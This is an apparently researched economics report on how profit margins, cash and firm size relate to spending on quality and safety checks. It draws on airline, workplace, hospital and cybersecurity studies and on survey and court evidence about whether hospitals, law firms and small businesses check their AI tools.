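Buyers face a similar problem when they choose an AI tool. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could hand any decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Without any information, people chose bad systems about as often as if they had picked at random. Some participants saw accuracy labels that made a third of the bad systems look as good as the good ones. The labels raised earnings when three or six of the ten systems were bad,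 but made no significant difference when nine were. The experiment used a fixed price and simulated systems, so it couldn't show whether good vendors would leave the market.

The argument that depends most on the margin itself comes from Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). A company that could get away with poor work for a while will keep up its quality only if it has enough future profit to lose. Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a month and could save 50 cents a case by secretly dropping its checks. It would save $30,000 over six months, after which its customers would notice and leave for good. If it normally earns one cent a case, it would lose $1,200 a year in profit, which is worth about $12,000 today at an interest rate of 10%, so it gains by dropping the checks. At five cents a case, it would lose about $60,000, so it keeps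 checking.

A seller whose price barely covers its costs will always earn more by cheating on quality. Customers who realise this will pay only for the lowest quality, even if they would pay more for work they could trust.

The profit that counts here is what the company would lose if its customers left, which is not quite the same as its operating margin. It includes money sunk into things the company can't resell, such as a brand. It also depends on sales volume, so a giant retailer with a thin margin has plenty to lose. Klein and Leffler also assume that if a company cheats one customer, all the others know by their next purchase. If nobody ever traces an error back to the company, even a very high margin won't keep it honest.

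If companies check less because customers can't see quality, they should check more once they can prove to customers that they do. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the ways sellers overcome this problem. Companies should also check their own payroll more carefully than the work they sell, because they notice payroll errors themselves.

### Why a thin margin can make a company more careful

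A company with a thin margin may have more reason to fear a mistake. Suppose an error would cost $60,000, which one company can pay out of savings. Another has only $40,000 and can't borrow, so the error would close the business, which is worth $300,000 to its owner. A $1,000 check that lowers the chance of the error by one percentage point saves the first company an average of $600 and the second $3,000, so only the second buys it.

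This works only if the business is worth saving. An owner who earns almost nothing and expects no improvement has little to lose by closing. The owner's loss also stops at $300,000, whether the error costs $60,000 or $2 million. An owner can therefore be very careful about medium-sized errors but not nearly careful enough about enormous ones.

Businesses that sell in large volumes at thin margins often control their work strictly, and their volume explains this better than their margins do. A company with a million similar cases can spread the cost of testing over all of them, and it will soon notice if the error rate rises. The margin explains less because a $15 mistake costs a company $15 whatever its margin, even though it wipes out the profit on 50 cases for a company that earns 30 cents on each.

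A well-known name gives a company another reason to be careful. Akerlof observed that American restaurant chains mostly appear along highways, where few customers know the local restaurants and the chain's hamburger is better than the local average. Thin-margin companies may also seem more careful as a group than they are, because those that made too many mistakes may already have closed.

Fear of failure can also lead an owner to gamble. Suppose a company must repay $50,000 at the end of the year, and staying in business is worth $100,000 to the owner on top of any cash left over. Checks cost $15,000, and without them there is a 20% chance of an error that bankrupts the company. If the company would have $60,000 after paying for checks, the owner gets $110,000 with them and an average of $100,000 without them, so the owner buys them. If it would have only $40,000 after paying for checks,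 it couldn't repay the debt and would be sure to fail. Without them it has $55,000 and an 80% chance of surviving, so the owner drops them.

Being a little closer to failure can thus make one company more careful and another reckless. Comparing average spending could miss both effects because they cancel out. A company that cuts back near bankruptcy also isn't necessarily gambling. *Dynamic risk management* (Rampini, Sufi and Viswanathan, 2014) finds that airlines hedge much less against fuel prices as they approach distress, and attributes this to a lack of collateral.

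The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Checks it affects most | What should raise spending on them | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of cash | Tests and audits that pay off later | A loan or a tax refund | Proof of checking that customers can see |
| Few assets | Checks against rare disasters, and settings that limit the damage | More of the owners' own money in the company | A secured loan |
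| Fixed costs | Local evaluations and audits | More cases, or a shared test | A higher margin on the same number of cases |
| Hidden quality | Checks on work sold to customers | Proof that customers can see, or more profit from repeat business | A tax refund |
| Fear of ruin | Checks against errors just large enough to close the company | Smaller savings, if the business is worth keeping | More savings in a company that could already pay for the error |
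| Gambling near failure | Any check that uses up cash needed to survive | Enough money to survive without a gamble | A little more money that still leaves the company short |

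## What other industries show about profits and spending on quality and safety

Airlines, factories, mines and hospitals were recording accidents, injuries and deaths long before AI tools came into use. Economists have compared these records with company accounts to see whether safety suffers when money is short. Most of their studies measure harm rather than spending, because few companies track what they spend on safety. A rise in accidents may therefore come from a smaller safety budget or from tired staff doing more work on the same budget.

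### Airlines

The best-known study uses the operating margin itself. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. An event counted as an accident if it caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The average airline had only about 1.3 accidents a year, so the study used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events:

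expected accidents = departures × e^(a + b × last year's margin + other factors).

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience and the year. Using the previous year's margin matters because the cost of an accident would lower the margin in the year it happened.

An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is one fewer accident per four million flights. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly 15% fewer accidents to slightly more accidents. The link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so the pattern is unlikely to come entirely from good managers making some airlines both safer and more profitable.

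The link was strongest among airlines with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, where each extra point of margin went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. The six largest airlines showed no clear link, although the differences between the size groups could be due to chance. The contrast was sharper for incidents, which are dangerous events that stop short of an accident. Each extra point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. The incident figures are less reliable because airlines have some discretion over which incidents they report.

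Rose could not tell whether the cause was a lack of cash, limited liability or passengers' inability to see how safe an airline is. If cash were the whole explanation, airlines with more working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts) should have had fewer incidents. This was true of medium-sized airlines, but small and large ones with more working capital reported more incidents. The study gives stronger evidence that margins affect safety than it does for any particular explanation.

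Later studies have mostly found the same link between financial trouble and accidents. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found an inverse relationship between profitability and accidents in later US data. Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, examined 372 airlines in 70 countries and found that the profitable ones had fewer accidents.

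Peter Madsen, a management professor, disputes that accident risk rises steadily as profits fall. In data on 133 US airlines and 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007, the risk was highest at airlines that were very close to their profit targets, according to BYU, Madsen's university. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its target, an accident was 7% less likely. Madsen suggests that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. His result implies that airlines far below their targets are fairly safe, which conflicts with the other studies on the companies that worry regulators most. If the same pattern held for AI tools, a manager would be most likely to skip output review when just short of a target, for example when dropping a week of review would save the last $2,000 needed for the quarter.

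Fuel prices affect an airline's profits but are outside its control, whereas profits also depend partly on its own decisions. *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) found that the US industry's safety record worsened when fuel prices and interest rates rose. The study examined whether managers were cutting corners or worried employees were making more mistakes, using safety violations as a sign of the first and employees' online reviews as a sign of the second. The results favoured the first explanation. Both measures are rough, and because a change in fuel prices affects every airline at once, its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes in the economy.

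Even a rich airline may take too little care. Stamolampros cites an earlier estimate that a crash costs an airline about 1% of its market value on average, or $4.5 million, which is much less than it costs society. Many buyers of AI tools have the same incentive to take too little care, and their customers also can't see how carefully they work. But regulators set minimum standards for airlines and investigators look into their accidents, while nobody investigates most wrong bills. Fewer rules stop a buyer from cutting AI checks, so money could affect those checks more than it affects aircraft maintenance.

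### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, come closer to isolating the effect of cash. They matched injury records from about 25,000 US workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 listed companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries were 5.6% higher the next year. The average workplace had about four injuries a year for every 100 employees, so the increase is roughly one more injury a year for every 430 employees. Future debt was not linked to current injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

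Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Their better evidence on cash comes from three events that gave some companies money or took it away for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they compared the affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere.

| Event | Effect on cash | Change in injuries, scaled to a large cash shock | Main weakness |
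|---|---|---:|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Companies with foreign profits gained | 8.7% fewer | These companies may differ in unseen ways |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Companies with much debt falling due lost | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Other businesses owned by oil producers gained when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

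The percentages look large partly because Cohn and Wardlaw scaled them up to a change in cash flow worth about 15% of a company's assets. The tax holiday and the credit crisis changed cash by only about 4% of assets, and changed injuries by less than 3%. None of the three tests is convincing alone, but the events affected different companies, so any other explanation would have to produce the same pattern three times. Cohn and Wardlaw also mention an earlier study, with a smaller sample, in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, though it counted violations found by inspectors rather than injuries.

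This is the strongest support for the idea that companies postpone useful precautions because they lack cash. Like a local evaluation of an AI tool, safety training costs money now and pays off slowly, by preventing accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000, though the figure rests on many assumptions. If it is roughly right, companies short of cash were cutting precautions that would have saved them money.

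The effect probably won't be the same size for AI tools. It was about 50% larger in industries with a lot of machinery and buildings, whereas many AI buyers are offices. On the other hand, every company in the study was publicly traded and could raise money in ways a billing office can't.

Borrowing doesn't always help, because lenders can demand cost cuts. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened at companies that had broken the terms of their loans, and attributes this to such demands. Borrowing may therefore help a buyer pay for an audit this year but lead it to check its tools less well in a later year if it misses a loan condition.

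Work can also become more dangerous when income rises. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more money for safety, but each hour a miner spends on training or repairs also costs it more in lost production. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world metal prices to see which effect was larger in US mines. Injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially with prices. But injuries fell when a shock gave mines more cash without making production more valuable.

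An office that uses AI tools faces the same choice when orders increase. If a clerk could earn the company $60 an hour on new work, an hour spent reviewing AI output costs the company that $60, even if the clerk's wage is $30. The company may therefore check less while its margin and bank balance grow. A study that followed AI buyers through a boom could wrongly conclude that money makes them careless, when they check less because their clerks' time is worth more on new work.

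### Hospitals that lost credit

US bank regulators run stress tests to check whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Banks often respond by lending less to risky borrowers, including hospitals. *Merchants of death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2022) compared 505 hospitals that had loans from newly tested banks with about 3,150 that did not, from 2010 to 2016. Regulators chose the banks by their size, not by the health of the hospitals' patients.

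The affected hospitals paid about 0.6 to 0.75 percentage points more in interest, and their new loans were about a third smaller. The extra interest cost the average hospital roughly $1.1 million a year, compared with average profits of $8 million. The hospitals made up for it by each admitting about 367 more patients a year without a matching increase in doctors. Their profit margins rose by 1.2 percentage points.

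Care got worse. Patients were less satisfied on all eight questions in a national survey, and staff more often failed to give the right treatment in time. The number of pneumonia patients who died within 30 days rose by 9.6%, or about 1.7 more deaths a year at each affected hospital. Some of that increase could reflect the larger number of patients, but the death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, also rose. Deaths from heart failure did not change significantly, though many hospitals had no figures for them.

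The loss of credit probably caused both the higher margins and the additional deaths in these hospitals, so comparing only margins and deaths would wrongly suggest that higher margins are bad for patients. The same thing could happen with AI tools. Suppose a billing office loses its credit line and responds by putting twice as many claims through its tool, with the same clerk checking them. The clerk then has half as long for each claim. The office's accounts and review budget wouldn't reveal this problem, because its margin has risen and it spends as much on review as before.

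A hospital's cash seems to have mattered more than the size of its group. In the *Online Appendix for "Merchants of Death"*, Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues report milder effects at hospitals that had more cash before the shock, and no clear difference between large and small hospital groups. The effects were generally stronger at hospitals in groups with a large share of the region's revenue. Patients there had fewer other places to go, so a hospital risked losing less business by letting care get worse. This fits the argument that a company takes more care when it could lose repeat business, and suggests that competition can protect quality when customers notice at least some of the decline.

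Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?*, studied a different financial shock, using data on 34.2 million hospital stays from 2004 to 2014. Some Californian hospitals happened to have more than a fifth of their long-term debt falling due in 2008, when borrowing was very hard. The death rate rose by about 0.1 percentage points more at these hospitals than at similar ones, or about 4% of the average rate. For-profit hospitals accounted for the increase, while nonprofit hospitals with as much debt falling due showed no increase.

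US law forbids nonprofit hospitals to pay out profits to owners, and Gao and colleagues found that they held much more cash than for-profit hospitals. Under pressure, for-profit hospitals cut spending on medical staff and equipment more than nonprofits did. The two kinds of hospital have different aims, so cash may not explain the whole difference between them. But hospitals with more cash did better in general, and when a 2013 change in credit ratings let cash-rich hospitals borrow more, deaths fell at the for-profit ones as a result. For AI buyers, this suggests looking at how much money owners leave in the business as well as how much it earns.

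The extra deaths in California were mostly among patients with public insurance or high-risk diagnoses. These patients had little part in the hospital's decision to borrow, and some had arrived through the emergency department, with no real choice of hospital.

Losing money doesn't always lead hospitals to cut patient care directly. In *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?*, Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017) studied nonprofit hospitals whose investments lost value in the 2008 stock market crash and found no evidence that they cut treatment costs. Hospitals with large losses did drop some unprofitable services and, according to the 2013 working-paper version, delayed buying health information technology. Such purchases are easier to postpone than treatment. This fits the prediction that a lack of cash mainly delays tests and audits, which can wait as long as nobody stops the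 AI tool from running in the meantime.

### How much security is worth buying

Computer security is closer to AI verification than aviation is, because organizations of every size have to buy it and its benefit is preventing losses. The UK government's annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey regularly finds that large businesses are more likely than small ones to have assessed their security risks. Whether small businesses spend too little depends on what they stand to lose and how much protection each pound buys.

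Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting researchers, published the standard model of this choice in 2002. A company without protection expects to lose L dollars a year to attacks. Each dollar of protection helps less than the one before. A simple curve with this property is the one that Lijo used for the search for errors in AI output. After the company spends z dollars, its expected loss is

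L × e^(−z/k),

where k is the amount of spending that removes 63% of the remaining risk. The company should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of loss, which happens at

z = k × ln(L/k).

As a share of the original expected loss, this spending is ln(L/k) divided by L/k. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when L/k equals e (about 2.72). Gordon and Loeb proved that the same limit holds for two families of curves, one of which has this shape. So a company that expects to lose $100,000 a year should never spend more than about $37,000 a year on preventing that loss, and often much less.

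If k is $20,000 and the expected loss is $100,000, the company should spend about $32,000, which reduces the expected loss to $20,000. If the expected loss is below $20,000 to begin with, the company should spend nothing, because even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss. A small firm with little to steal may therefore be right to spend a smaller share of its expected loss than a large one, or to buy no extra protection. As in the rule for checking a warranty claim, the formula doesn't include the profit margin.

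However, the company spends much less on protection when customers bear most of the loss. If they bear three quarters of the $100,000, the company counts only $25,000 and spends about $4,500, a seventh of what it would spend if it bore the whole loss. The remaining expected loss is then $80,000 in total instead of $20,000.

The 37% limit depends on the shape of the curve. A single control that costs $60,000 and removes the whole $100,000 loss is worth buying, even though $60,000 is 60% of the loss. Some AI precautions, such as removing a tool's permission to send payments, work this way. Output review fits the curve better because each extra minute finds fewer errors.

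The model may be easier to apply to AI errors than to the attacks it was made for. Attackers can look for the weakest company and change methods when defences improve, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. A billing office, by contrast, can use old claims to measure its AI tool's error rate and the share of errors its clerk catches. It will have more trouble estimating the cost of errors that reach patients and that the office never hears about.

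## Which hospitals, law firms and small businesses check their AI tools

US hospitals report in a national survey whether they test their AI tools, and researchers can compare the answers with each hospital's operating margin. This evidence is more direct than that in most studies of airlines, factories and mines, which had to judge a company's care by its accidents. The evidence on law firms and small businesses is weaker, consisting mainly of court records about lawyers whose errors came to light and surveys about whether anybody looks at the output.

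The American Hospital Association runs the hospital survey. It writes to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems answer it. The questions on testing cover predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment. Hospitals report how many of their models they have tested on data from their own hospital or health system. They answer separately for accuracy and for bias, which here means that a model works better for some groups of patients than for others.

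### Margins and testing

In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and several colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that both kinds of testing were more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger system.

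This is the most direct evidence that margins and AI checking are related, though both reports give the direction of the difference but not its size. The comparison may also reveal little about thin margins. In two later papers, Nong and other researchers counted a hospital's margin as high if it was in the top fifth, so the other four fifths included both hospitals that lose money and hospitals that earn a comfortable profit. If the 2023 analysis used the same cutoff, it shows that the most profitable hospitals test more than the rest, but not that a hospital with a 1% margin tests less than one with a 6% margin.

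Hospitals with high margins may also test more because they can afford staff who know how. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses the 2025 survey. It found that among hospitals with predictive AI, those in the top fifth by margin were 15 percentage points more likely to have built some of their models themselves, after adjusting for size, ownership, system membership and records vendor. A hospital that builds a model already employs people who can test one, but a hospital that buys a finished model may not. A hospital without such staff would benefit more from funding for an analyst's salary than from a one-off grant for a test.

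Nong's team suggests several reasons besides cost why a hospital might skip a test. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the hospital may underestimate the harm, lack the technical skill, have no financial incentive to test, or believe that nobody requires it to. A higher margin could pay for the test and the skill, but it wouldn't give the hospital more to gain from testing.

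Testing also depended on what the tool was for. Hospitals that used models to predict the course of an inpatient's illness were the most likely to test, and those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up were less likely. Errors in administrative tools may still harm people other than the hospital. The journalists' association describes a scheduling tool that clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined. The tool predicted missed appointments partly from patients' ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked the appointments it expected patients to miss. If both patients came, they had less time with the clinician.

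A fuller schedule benefits the hospital at the expense of patients' time. The university's health system chose instead to offer flexible appointments, video visits and help with transport. A hospital that measured only unused appointments might have judged the tool a success.

### Independent hospitals and hospital systems

ONC, the federal office for health information technology, has published newer figures from the same survey. The table shows the share of hospitals with predictive AI that tested all or most of their models, or monitored them after installation.

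| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 64% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Nonprofit | 60% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
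| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another records vendor | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and system members grew from 22 percentage points to 35, mostly because more system members tested. The three-point fall at independent hospitals could easily be chance. Only 37% of the 460 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so their testing rate for that year is based on about 170 hospitals and has a margin of error of roughly seven points.

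New users could also have lowered the figure. The share of independent hospitals with predictive AI rose from 31% to 37%, so about one user in six was new. If none of the new users had tested anything yet, about 49% of the earlier users would have, a higher share than in 2023.

Belonging to a hospital system seems to matter much more than a hospital's size. In 2024, the share of hospitals that tested their AI tools for accuracy was only about ten percentage points lower among those with fewer than 100 beds than among larger ones, and in 2023 there was no statistically clear difference. Fixed costs could explain this, because a system can spread the cost of one evaluation over all its hospitals, including the small ones.

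A hospital system may also have more money or better data staff. The rows of the table overlap, since a single hospital can be small, independent, government-owned and a customer of a minor records vendor, and we can't tell from these raw figures which of those matters. Such overlap can make a large difference, as Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* when they studied a different question, which hospitals adopted generative AI (tools that produce text or other content).

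In the researchers' 2024 data, independent hospitals were 36 percentage points less likely than system members to use generative AI or to plan to within a year. After adjusting for records vendor, experience with predictive AI and other characteristics, the researchers found a difference of two points, which could have been zero. The same adjustments reduced the lead of high-margin hospitals over the rest from 22 points to five. The adjusted figures may understate the role of money, since money helps a hospital get the vendor and the experience. But a raw gap in testing could also shrink after similar adjustments.

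For-profit hospitals reported the most testing, at 83% for accuracy. This counts against the idea that pressure for profit reduces checking, especially since for-profit hospitals made the deeper cuts in Gao and colleagues' study. However, the 83% may reflect decisions at only a few companies. For-profit hospitals reported the same rate of testing for accuracy as for bias in both years, while every other group tested less for bias. The share using models they had built themselves also fell from 83% to 43% in one year. About 150 hospitals deciding separately would be unlikely to produce such figures, but a few large chains answering for all their hospitals could. A for-profit hospital also doesn't necessarily have a high margin.

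The testing rates cover only hospitals that use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of system members. Combined with the testing rates, these figures imply that 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members used predictive AI without reporting that they tested most of their models for accuracy. Since systems include more than two thirds of US hospitals, they also accounted for about two thirds of the AI users that didn't report this testing, and help for independent hospitals alone would miss them.

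### What a "yes" in the survey means

These figures are self-reported, and the survey does not define what counts as a test, so a hospital that checked 50 predictions against patient outcomes can give the same answer as one that checked 20,000.

System members can also answer yes when a model was tested only on other hospitals' patients, because the question asks about data from "your hospital or health system". For example, a system might test a sepsis model at its large teaching hospital, and its rural hospitals could then report a local evaluation too. If the rural patients are older or have different illnesses, the test may not show how well the model works for them. The 35-point gap between system members and independent hospitals therefore probably overstates how much more likely system members are to test models on their own patients.

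Many respondents didn't know whether a test had taken place. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested at least some of their models for accuracy and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. For bias, 21% didn't know. Independent hospitals made up only about a sixth of these hospitals, so the ones that didn't report testing most of their models could in principle all have answered "don't know".

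Only 3% of hospitals said that nobody was accountable for evaluating their models, and 66% had a committee or task force for it. Yet the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024, according to Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. This uncertainty is a bad sign in itself, since the survey goes to the person who should know most. A hospital that doesn't know who built a model also can't easily ask the developer for test results.

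About half of hospitals didn't answer the 2024 survey. Huang and colleagues found that nonrespondents were more often small, rural and independent. To correct for this, both they and ONC gave more weight to responses from hospitals similar to those that didn't respond. This weighting can't correct for differences in how carefully hospitals check their models, though, and a hospital that has tested its models may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them.

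The hospital data show some link between testing and high margins, though its strength is unknown, and a large difference between independent hospitals and systems. They don't show that hospitals spend too little on testing, because a hospital with one well-studied model might reasonably rely on tests done elsewhere. Epic's sepsis model, which did poorly in an outside evaluation, and the scheduling tool in San Francisco suggest that some untested tools do harm that a test would reveal, but neither case shows how common such tools are.

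### Generative AI and the record of testing

The first hospitals to adopt generative AI were not the ones that tested their older models most thoroughly. Everson and colleagues looked at 1,752 hospitals with predictive AI and counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital applied to most or all of its models.

| Checks applied to most or all predictive models | Share of hospitals | Already using generative AI in 2024 |
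|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33% | 28% |
| One | 10% | 61% |
| Two | 11% | 55% |
| Three | 47% | 40% |

Hospitals that applied none of the checks often had no plans to use generative AI. Among hospitals that used it or planned to within a year, those with all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely than those with one to be using it already, after adjusting for other characteristics. Everson and colleagues suggest that the hospitals with all three checks were more cautious and wanted better evidence before adopting it.

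Testing an AI tool delays the savings it would bring, a cost that appears in no budget. If a tool would save a hospital $20,000 a month, three months of testing costs $60,000 in lost savings on top of the price of the test. A hospital that badly needs the savings has more reason not to wait, even if someone else pays for the test.

From the figures in the table, about 23% of the hospitals already using generative AI had applied none of the three checks to most of their predictive models. Those models are older tools, and the hospitals may have treated generative AI differently. High-margin hospitals, which did more testing, were also about six percentage points more likely than others to be using generative AI already rather than planning to, so they had more tools to test.

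Generative AI has since spread very quickly in hospitals. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% used it in 2025. The share using tools integrated with their medical records rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper covers who uses the tools, what they use them for, and who built them, but not testing. ONC's figures on testing come from a survey that ended in September 2024, before many of these hospitals had any generative AI to test.

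In 2025, 73% of hospitals had software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes, by far the most common use of AI. Tools that suggest billing codes from the patient's record were in 45% of hospitals, and many had both. A clinician or coder can correct each note or code before anyone relies on it, so output review matters more for these tools than for a risk score. The survey's questions about local evaluation don't measure output review, because doctors could read every draft or sign notes unread whether or not their hospital evaluates its tools.

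Generative AI is also reaching hospitals with less experience of testing. In 2025, critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, were eight percentage points less likely than other hospitals to have predictive AI, other things being equal, but there was no clear difference for generative AI. In 2024, only 59% of critical access hospitals with predictive AI had tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 74% of other hospitals. Hospitals using AI reported an average of about nine uses for it. Testing note-taking software doesn't measure how accurately AI assigns billing codes, so a small hospital may have to pay the fixed cost of a local evaluation many times.

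### Lawyers who cited invented cases

The best-known evidence on checking in law firms comes from its failures. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 US court cases with rulings from June 2023 to October 2025. In each, a lawyer's filing contained errors that the court or the other side traced to AI or suspected AI had caused. Often the lawyer had cited a case that the AI tool invented. Pfefferkorn took the cases from a database that the French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin maintains, and looked up the size of the firms responsible.

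The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Solo practices made up 50.4% of them, and firms with 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. Pfefferkorn sometimes guessed that a lawyer worked alone, for example from a firm's name, but a few wrong guesses would hardly change these percentages.

These shares of the failures are not enough to conclude that small firms check less, because a failure rate also depends on how many filings each kind of firm prepares with AI. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI, and 100 of them cite invented cases, 90 from small firms and 10 from large ones. If small firms filed 9,000 of the briefs, both kinds of firm have a failure rate of 1%. If small firms filed only 6,000, their failure rate is 1.5%, six times the 0.25% rate of large firms.

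Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the US legal profession, so they would account for many of the failures even if all lawyers were equally careful. Adjusting for the number of firms wouldn't make the comparison fair, because a firm with 1,000 lawyers files far more than a lawyer working alone. Adjusting for the number of lawyers wouldn't either, since many never go to court and not all use AI. Researchers could get closer by taking a random sample of court filings, using software to look up every cited case, and comparing error rates by firm size. They would still need to know which filings involved AI, because a low error rate could mean either that a firm checks carefully or that it doesn't use AI.

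Five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, and all five worked alone or in small firms. This is only weak evidence that such lawyers are more likely to reappear, because if 90% of the lawyers in the database work alone or in small firms, five picked at random would have a 59% chance of all doing so.

Even if small firms do fail more often, thin margins are an unlikely explanation. In US tax data, lawyers in business alone kept 46% of their revenue before paying themselves. A lack of time and colleagues is a more likely cause, and Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, too little support and personal troubles such as illness. A large firm can have a junior lawyer look up every citation, while a lawyer working alone has to do it personally.

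How lawyers charge could also affect how much they check. The faulty filings came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's in 31%. Many plaintiffs' lawyers earn a share of the winnings, so they aren't paid more for an extra hour of checking, while a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge it to the client. But plaintiffs' firms may also be smaller, which could explain the difference, and these figures also lack a base rate.

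The legal cases are better evidence of underinvestment than the hospital survey because one of the checks costs so little. Looking up whether a cited case exists takes about a minute, so checking a brief with 15 citations takes 15 minutes, or $75 at $300 an hour. If an invented case costs the client, the other side and the court a total of $5,000, and the lookup catches nearly every invented case, the check is worth doing whenever more than 1.5% of such briefs contain one.

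The threshold was probably easy to reach. Pfefferkorn cites a study by Stanford colleagues that found high levels of invented or false information in all the legal research tools it examined, including products from LexisNexis and the owner of Westlaw. Newer tools may invent fewer cases, but checking whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument still requires reading it. That can take hours for a long brief and won't always be worth the cost.

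Many of these lawyers didn't weigh the cost of checking, because they didn't understand that the tool could be wrong. Lijo's AI reviewer made the same mistake when it received an error rate ten times too low. A higher margin wouldn't correct that belief, and specialist products didn't always prevent the errors. Of the 34 cases that identified a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved LexisNexis's.

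People without a lawyer caused more of these incidents than lawyers did. Charlotin's database listed 160 US cases in which people representing themselves had filed documents with such errors. These litigants have no profit margin, and many use free or cheap AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer. They also have nobody trained to judge the result.

### Small businesses

For its *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 3,500 private companies with at least five employees by telephone in early 2025. About 16% used AI. Of these, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of the AI's outputs or decisions, 67% reported a significant amount, and 2% reported none.

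The percentages cover companies of every size but mainly describe small ones, because DSIT weighted the answers to match the country's businesses, most of which are small. If small companies made up nine tenths of the AI users, at most 2.2% of them reported no checking. Mousicos's finding that small and medium-sized businesses spend about a quarter of their AI time on rework also suggests that somebody usually looks at the output.

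A company can count as checking its outputs if someone glances at them before sending them. The survey answers come from the person in charge of technology, who may not know what other employees do. DSIT points out that the survey misses AI that staff use without the company's knowledge. If a clerk pastes a customer's complaint into a private chatbot account and copies the reply without checking it, neither the tool nor the lack of checking appears in the figures.

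In follow-up interviews, 100 businesses most often named accuracy and data security as challenges in using AI safely. Most said their concerns hadn't stopped or delayed them. This may be reasonable if they read every output and use AI mainly to draft marketing text. It would be more worrying in a company that lets the tool decide which customers get a refund.

The UK survey asked about output review, whereas the hospital survey asked about local evaluation. If fixed costs are the main obstacle for small buyers, we would expect them to read outputs but skip formal tests. The surveys are consistent with this, since hardly any UK companies reported no review and most independent US hospitals didn't report testing most of their models. But the comparison is only suggestive because companies and hospitals differ in many ways. Asking the same companies about both kinds of checking would be a better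 test.

Larger companies are more likely to use AI. In DSIT's survey, 36% of large businesses used it, against 14% of the smallest. By June 2026, the Office for National Statistics put the figures at 49% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 28% for those with fewer than ten. The two surveys define AI use differently, but use has clearly spread, rising from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% among businesses with ten or more employees. Many current users therefore adopted AI after DSIT's interviews, and they may check more or less than the early users.

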